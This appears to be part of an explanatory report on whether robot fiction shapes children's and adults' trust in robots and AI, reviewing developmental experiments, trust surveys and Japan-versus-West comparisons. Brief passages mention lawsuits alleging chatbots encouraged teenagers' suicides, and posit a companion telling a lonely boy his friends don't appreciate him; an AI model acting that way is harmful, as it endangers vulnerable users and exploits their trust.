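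Some children see the purple robot give the right answers and others see the orange one give them, so a favourite colour can't explain the result. The second step shows which robot the child would ask, and the third shows which one the child believes. A child who is guessing will pick the accurate robot half the time, and will pick it for four objects in a row one time in 16. Researchers therefore need to test many children to distinguish trust from guessing.

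Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, tested 102 three-year-olds, who learned names from a pair of social robots or a pair of lifeless machines. The children trusted the accurate member of the pair more, especially if they thought it had a mind. BOLD's *The social robot teacher* describes having a mind as the ability to think, make decisions or know things, and calls it the biggest influence on whether children trusted the accurate robot.

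If films make it easier to believe that robots have minds, they might also make three-year-olds more willing to learn from them. But the children in this experiment formed their opinions of the robots' minds while taking part, and the experiment did not compare children who had seen such films with children who had not.

In other experiments, one of the two informants is a person. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 online videos of a human and a robot naming objects. For some children both were reliable, for others only the human was, and for the rest only the robot was. Children preferred to believe whichever had been right before. When both had been right, they leaned towards the robot. They also tended to favour the robot when asked whom they liked, much more strongly than they favoured its answers.

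So these children relied on their fondness for the robot only when accuracy didn't show them whom to believe. Friendly robots on screen might be one source of that fondness, and novelty might be another. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* points out that children's initial excitement about robots could bias their answers. The children also saw the robot only on video, where it may have seemed like a cartoon character.

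Another experiment gave children a choice between an accurate robot and a woman who misnamed familiar things. Huang (2023) reports in *Preschoolers and competent robot* that five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot, while three-year-olds had no preference. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new children, replacing Nao, a small humanoid robot, with Cozmo, which looks like a toy truck. The New Daily (2023) reports that the older children again tended to follow the robot. If looks matter this little, children don't need a robot to resemble Baymax to believe it, which counts against the narrowest version of the mental-model explanation.

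However, young children do not always favour robots. In Li and Yow's *Do children really have a trust bias*, 120 children aged three and a half to five and a half watched a single informant, either a Nao robot or a person, instead of choosing between two. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* reports that younger children were more willing to accept new information from a person who had been wrong than from a robot that had. According to Neuroscience News' *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans*, older children distrusted both people and robots with a bad record.

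These findings are compatible with those of Stower and colleagues. A young child who has always learned from people may give them the benefit of the doubt and still find a robot more exciting when neither has made a mistake. In both cases, the child's age and the informant's record of accuracy matter more than a general liking for robots.

Errors in the selective trust task are far easier to notice than errors made by a real chatbot. A four-year-old can tell that a hairbrush is not a teddy bear, but a ten-year-old who gets a false but plausible account of the Romans from a chatbot has no such clue, and may have asked because she didn't know the answer. Children could therefore get a perfect score on the task and still believe too much of what AI tells them.

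Young children can also copy a machine without judging whether it is competent. *Honest machines*, a review of research on trustworthy technology for children, describes preschoolers who imitated the robot Nao's actions even when those actions were obviously useless, much as they would have copied a person. The review warns that young children readily believe a machine has intentions if it moves or behaves in a lifelike way.

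### Scepticism and creepiness in older children

If each generation trusted robots more than the last, children should trust them more than adults do. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* compares the two groups directly. In the study, 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner, who gave a run of correct answers and then a run of wrong ones. After each answer, the partner reacted in a way that made the mistakes seem accidental, accidental but regretted, or deliberately unhelpful.

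The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children or the adults did, and became even more sceptical after errors. If the popular claim about films is right, they had presumably grown up with friendlier robots in films than many of the adults had. Their scepticism may have had little to do with robots, though. The experiment was partly designed to compare robots with people, and children who have just started school may be strict with anyone who gets words wrong.

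Comfort with robots also changes with age. In 2019, Kimberly Brink, Kurt Gray and Henry Wellman published a study of 240 people aged 3 to 18, each of whom saw either a very human-like robot or a machine-like one. Those older than about nine found the human-like robot creepier, as adults do, but younger children did not. The uncanny valley therefore seems to develop during childhood.

Younger children were also more at ease with a robot if they thought it could think for itself, while older children found such a robot creepier. Together with Brink and Wellman's result for three-year-olds, this makes the popular claim harder to defend. A film that persuades children that robots have minds might make a four-year-old more trusting and comfortable but a twelve-year-old more uneasy.

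The study also suggests that early impressions may not last, since ease with human-like robots appears to fade within a few years. Comfort with robots that don't look human, like WALL-E and Baymax, may still last. The difference between age groups could also be a cohort effect, since the researchers saw each child only once. If so, today's teenagers should find human-like robots less creepy than teenagers did then. Repeating the study would be a fairly inexpensive way to settle the question.

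An earlier experiment, described by Peter Kahn and his colleagues in 2012, examined a more personal kind of trust. Ninety children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. An adult then interrupted a game and put Robovie into a closet, although it protested. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said Robovie had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with secrets. Most also thought it deserved fair treatment, but they accepted that people could buy and sell it. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to see it as a being with a mind and some moral standing.

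Trusting Robovie with a secret is different from trusting it to name an object. A child might confide in a robot because she thinks it is loyal or because she thinks it has nobody to tell. Robovie was a poor confidant, because people were operating it from another room. Commercial AI companions have a similar weakness, since a company may store what users type.

None of these experiments was designed to test whether children's trust depends on the robots they have seen in stories. *Draw a Robot Task*, by Howard, Wilson and colleagues, came closest. They asked 32 American children aged 5 to 7 to draw a robot, then had them do a puzzle with a real one, called Misty. Most (69%) drew a box-shaped robot but gave it many more lifelike features, such as eyes and hands, than mechanical ones, such as buttons and wheels. Over half (55%) said their robot was alive.

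A drawing of a box with eyes resembles WALL-E, but it could equally show a toy or a robot from the 1950s. The researchers recorded how many televisions, tablets, computers and robots each family had and how often the child used technology, but found no detectable relationship between any of these and the drawings. They did not record which films or programmes the children watched, which cannot be inferred from the number of televisions at home, and they recommend that later studies ask about robots in the media.

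The drawings also revealed little about how children treated Misty. Howard and colleagues tested 27 correlations between features of the drawings and children's behaviour, and one was statistically significant. Seven-year-olds who drew more facial features spent more of the puzzle looking at the robot. Chance alone would typically produce one or two significant results in 27 tests, and only 15 children were in that group, so the finding at most justifies further study.

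### Does using AI build trust?

People who are comfortable with AI companions will presumably use them more, and that use could either build or destroy trust. People who use AI more trust it more, but this could be entirely because those who distrust it stop using it. Suppose 100 teenagers try a companion, and 40 trust it while 60 don't. If half of the 60 stop using it, the share of users who trust it rises from 40% to 57% (40 of 70), even though nobody has changed their mind.

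Surveys of whole populations avoid this problem, and they mostly show trust falling while use grows. The global survey found this between 2022 and 2024. *AI Trust Report 2026*, from the polling company Morning Consult (Laughlin, 2026), found that consumers' trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then slipped, although use continued to rise. AI had become one of the ten most distrusted of the 198 categories the company tracks, after adjusting for how well known each one is. These are opinions of an industry, however, and people often dislike an industry while relying on its products.

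Gillespie's team suspects that people have become warier because they have seen more of AI's limitations. The experiments with children support that explanation on a small scale, since children lose trust within minutes in an informant that makes obvious mistakes. The drop in trust between the ages of 14 and 15 in the Common Sense survey would also fit.

This process may affect companions less. A user can catch a chatbot's wrong date by checking a textbook, but a lonely boy has no easy way to check a chatbot's claim that his friends don't appreciate him, and he may be glad to hear it. Regular use could therefore lower trust in a companion's facts and raise trust in its goodwill. A survey with one question about trust would average the two and might show no change. Nobody seems to have followed the same young users for long enough to find out whether this happens.

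Lawsuits may also affect trust in AI. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. Other families have since brought similar cases. Late in 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

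These cases can't explain most of the fall in trust between 2022 and 2024, because the second survey began only a month after the first of the two suits. They also had no obvious immediate effect on trust in the industry, which peaked in Morning Consult's data two months after the suit against OpenAI. They may have contributed to the later decline, but it also coincided with arguments about jobs, misinformation and other issues.

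If the lawsuits changed young people's minds, they probably affected trust in companies' motives more than trust in chatbots' answers. Most American teenagers already doubted those motives before the suit against OpenAI. Parents may have reacted more strongly than their children, since they are more likely to follow the news and have more reason to be frightened by it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to survey the same families before and after a widely reported case, ask whether they had heard of it, and measure trust in a chatbot's facts separately from trust in its intentions.

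## Comparisons between countries

If stories shape how people feel about robots and AI, people in countries with different stories should feel differently about them. The best-known version of this argument compares Japan with the West. Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy and Doraemon, a robot cat from the future who looks after a hapless boy, so Japan is supposedly at ease with robots. The West is supposedly afraid of them because it grew up with Frankenstein's monster and the Terminator. In SBS's *Australians comfortable with robots*, robotics researcher David Silvera-Tawil said that more or less everyone in the field believes this.

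The contrast between the stories is partly accurate. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) traces the rebellious robots of Western fiction back to *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play that introduced the word "robot". Japanese comics of the 1950s had Astro Boy and a remote-controlled giant that fights crime for a boy detective. But the stories overlap, since American television also showed *Astro Boy*, and Japanese cinemas showed *Big Hero 6* under the title *Baymax*.

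### Attitudes to robots in seven countries

In an early test, *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) questioned 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them students. The Japanese were more worried than the others about robots' effect on society, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The groups did not differ detectably on the other two topics, interacting with robots and robots with emotions.

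In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) asked 467 people from seven countries the same 14 questions. Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots, and Mexicans were the most negative. The Japanese were less negative than the Germans and Chinese, but did not differ detectably from the Americans, British or Dutch.

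About half of these people belonged to online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and they liked robots more than the others did. Aibo community members made up 63% of the Americans and 60% of the Japanese, but only 24% of the Mexicans, so a country's average depends partly on how many of them it includes. The next table therefore covers only the people recruited at universities. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher scores are more negative. In the version on Bartneck's website, this breakdown has the wrong row labels, but rearranging the labels reproduces every country's overall average.

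| Country | People | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Robots with emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 1.45 | 2.40 | 3.38 |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 1.75 | 3.06 | 3.02 |
| Japan | 54 | 2.04 | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Netherlands | 28 | 2.10 | 2.69 | 3.01 |
| China | 20 | 2.22 | 2.71 | 3.23 |
| Germany | 68 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.49 |
| Mexico | 16 | 4.27 | 3.47 | 2.54 |

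Japan falls within the range of the Western countries in every column. Americans were the most relaxed about interacting with robots but the most uneasy about robots with emotions, probably the closest of the three topics to AI companions.

The Mexican score of 4.27 may be an error. It is nearly twice as high as any other score in its column, although Mexicans were among the least negative about robots with emotions. If someone scored the answers behind it the wrong way round, the true figure would be 6 − 4.27 = 1.73, close to the British one. Bartneck and colleagues advise caution about the Mexican results because the sample had only 16 people.

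### Japanese and American professors

MacDorman and colleagues compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University. Participants answered direct questions about robots and took implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort pictures and words using two keys. Someone who sorts faster when robots and weapons share a key than when people and weapons do probably associates weapons more with robots than with people. The table shows only men because they made up 95% of the Japanese group but about half of the American group.

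| Measure | Japanese men | American men |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for robots over people (−3 to +3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Warmth towards robots (−5 to +5) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| How safe robots seem (−5 to +5) | 0.02 | −0.51 |
| Automatic association of robots with pleasant words (0 = same as for people) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Automatic association of robots with weapons (0 = same as for people) | 0.15 | 0.23 |

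The Japanese men's stated opinions were slightly friendlier, as the popular account predicts, but both groups clearly preferred people. In the test with pleasant words, the two groups had the same results. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern among 669 people in Japan and the Netherlands, where the Japanese were more positive on a questionnaire but not on an implicit test.

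One possible reason is that Japanese people commonly think of their country as friendly to robots. MacDorman and colleagues point out that people who are unsure of their own attitudes may fall back on a popular explanation. If so, belief in the Astro Boy account could itself make Japanese respondents' answers friendlier to robots.

Implicit tests can pick up associations that people have absorbed from their culture without agreeing with them, so the results don't necessarily show what people think. But that should make the tests good at detecting the influence of national stories, and the identical scores for pleasant words therefore count against the popular account.

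Americans associated robots with weapons more strongly than the Japanese did. This could be due to *The Terminator*, but each group may have been thinking of its own country's robots, since American robotics funding had gone more to defence while Japan had invested heavily in social robots.

Age made a bigger difference than nationality on this test. Participants above the average age of 44 scored 0.26, and those below it scored 0.14. The younger group were about 20 or under when *The Terminator* came out, so encountering the character early in life does not seem to have given them a stronger association between robots and weapons. Younger participants also had more experience with robots, which may explain the difference.

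Academics who said they were not at all familiar with robots felt warmer towards them than the rest (1.53 versus 0.45). MacDorman and colleagues suggest that these people may picture characters from popular culture, while the others picture laboratory equipment. This slightly supports the idea that fictional robots create warmth, but it applies to both countries, and the warmth seems weaker among people who know real robots.

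### Meeting the same robot

People answering a questionnaire have to imagine a robot, and people in different countries may imagine different ones. In *Perception of an Android Robot in Japan and Australia* (2014), Haring, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues avoided this by having 55 people in Tokyo and 56 in Sydney meet the same model, an android that looks like a young Japanese woman. It spoke Japanese or English, asked them to move a box, and later asked them to touch its hand. At the end, each participant chose how much of a small sum to entrust to the robot, which might return more or less than it received.

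Australian participants liked the android more than Japanese participants did, both before and after meeting it, and entrusted it with more money. SBS reported that the Australians appeared more comfortable. But they rated its perceived safety lower, a measure that covers both how comfortable people feel and how dangerous the robot seems. The Japanese participants also moved their chairs closer with each task, from 128 cm to 116 cm on average, while the Australians stayed at about 123 cm.

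The experiment contradicts the popular account on liking robots and trusting them with money, but supports it on feeling comfortable with them. Haring and colleagues attribute the Australians' lower safety ratings to menacing robots in Western culture, although they did not ask participants what they had watched. They also suspect that some participants sent money because it was a clever move in the game, rather than because they trusted the robot.

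The android may have been an odd choice for this comparison. Japanese participants could compare it with the women they meet every day, and might notice flaws that Australians would miss. It is also much closer to the uncanny valley than Astro Boy or Doraemon, so fondness for those characters might not extend to it.

Haring (2015), in *Perception and Acceptability of Robots in the First Time Interaction*, ran a fairer test by introducing Robi, a small, toy-like humanoid, to 20 people in Japan and 22 in Australia. The two groups liked Robi about equally. The Japanese participants felt safer with it, but the difference became statistically significant only after the second of two sessions. If a lifetime of seeing friendly robots on screen explained the difference, it should have appeared from the start, so the way people experienced the sessions may matter more.

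In Kanya's diploma thesis, *Cultural Variations in Human-Agent Interaction* (2024), Japanese participants felt more uneasy than Austrians about the robot they were shown, which went against the popular account on comfort too.

### Excitement about AI and shared films

All of these studies concern robots, and most predate modern chatbots. The broadest recent comparison of attitudes to AI is Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about products that use AI and to expect more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Ipsos notes that many people feel both excited and nervous.

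Asia's excitement about AI is weak evidence for the Astro Boy account because an average for Asia reveals little about Japan. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several international surveys, finds the most consistent optimism in Southeast Asia, which does not include Japan. However, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, reports that more people are concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

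Films are a harder way to explain why Latin Americans are more excited about AI than people in the United States and Canada, since cinemas in both regions show largely the same Hollywood films, including *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*. Teenagers in France and the United States have also grown up with many of the same films, but in the Digital Wellness Lab's survey the French were less positive about AI's effect on young people.

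As with generations, a film that two countries have watched equally can't explain a difference in their comfort with AI unless their audiences react to it differently. Wide differences between countries that watch the same films therefore show that other causes have large effects, but films could still affect comfort with AI within each country.

Gallup's youth survey avoids one problem with these comparisons because all its participants are of the same generation. In most of its countries, participants tended to rate AI companionship as medium. This could reflect shared films, but the participants also share much the same chatbots.

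### Other differences between countries

Economic outlook is probably the most important rival explanation. In an earlier survey of 30 countries, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, excitement about AI seemed tied to how people saw the economy. Someone whose country is getting richer may expect AI to bring further gains, while someone with a secure job in a slow-growing country may see mainly what they could lose. This would fit the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, in which people in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI.

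Ipsos surveys people online, which may exaggerate the contrast. In poorer countries, people who are online tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole. People with high incomes trust AI much more than people with low incomes, so these samples could make a country seem keener on AI than it is.

Religion could influence both a country's stories and its attitudes. A common argument is that Christianity draws a sharp line between things with souls and things without, whereas Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, allows that a stone or a tree may have a spirit. A talking machine would then seem less unnatural in Japan, and Astro Boy would be a result of that outlook as much as a cause of it. Japanese researchers interviewed by MacDorman often gave this explanation, but none admitted to holding such beliefs. The argument also fits attitudes to AI poorly, because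 Latin America is overwhelmingly Christian and among the regions most excited about AI.

Japan's government and employers have given people practical reasons to welcome robots. The government has promoted them as a way to care for an ageing population without bringing in many foreign workers. MacDorman and colleagues report that when companies introduced robots, those in Japan tended to retrain their workers, while those in the United States more often dismissed them. Workers in the two countries could therefore have good reason to feel differently about robots at work even if they had watched the same cartoons.

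Language can affect both how people answer survey questions and how they react to robots. Bartneck and colleagues translated their questionnaire from Japanese into six languages and had it translated back to check for errors, but a word such as "uneasy" may still be stronger in one language than in another. Haring and colleagues cite an experiment in which Egyptians preferred a robot that spoke Arabic and were uncomfortable with a Japanese one, while Japanese participants felt the reverse. Evidently, a robot's language can affect people's comfort independently of fiction.

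People in different countries also use rating scales differently, so two people who are equally fond of a robot may give it different scores. Japanese respondents are known for preferring the middle of a scale, which could make them seem less enthusiastic than Australians. This habit can't easily explain why the same Japanese participants gave Haring's android higher marks for safety. Similarly, if people in Asia and Latin America just agreed with more of Ipsos's statements, they should have reported being more nervous as well as more excited.

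Comparing people within Japan would remove most of these differences. If Astro Boy made the country comfortable with robots, the largest difference in comfort should be between people who were children before he became famous in the 1950s and 1960s and people who were children afterward. The people on either side of that divide are now in their seventies and eighties, so Japanese people in their twenties and sixties should differ little. MacDorman and colleagues mention a 2007 study in which younger Japanese people did not necessarily like robots more than older people did. But the study took place at a robot exhibition, where visitors of any age had probably come because they liked robots.
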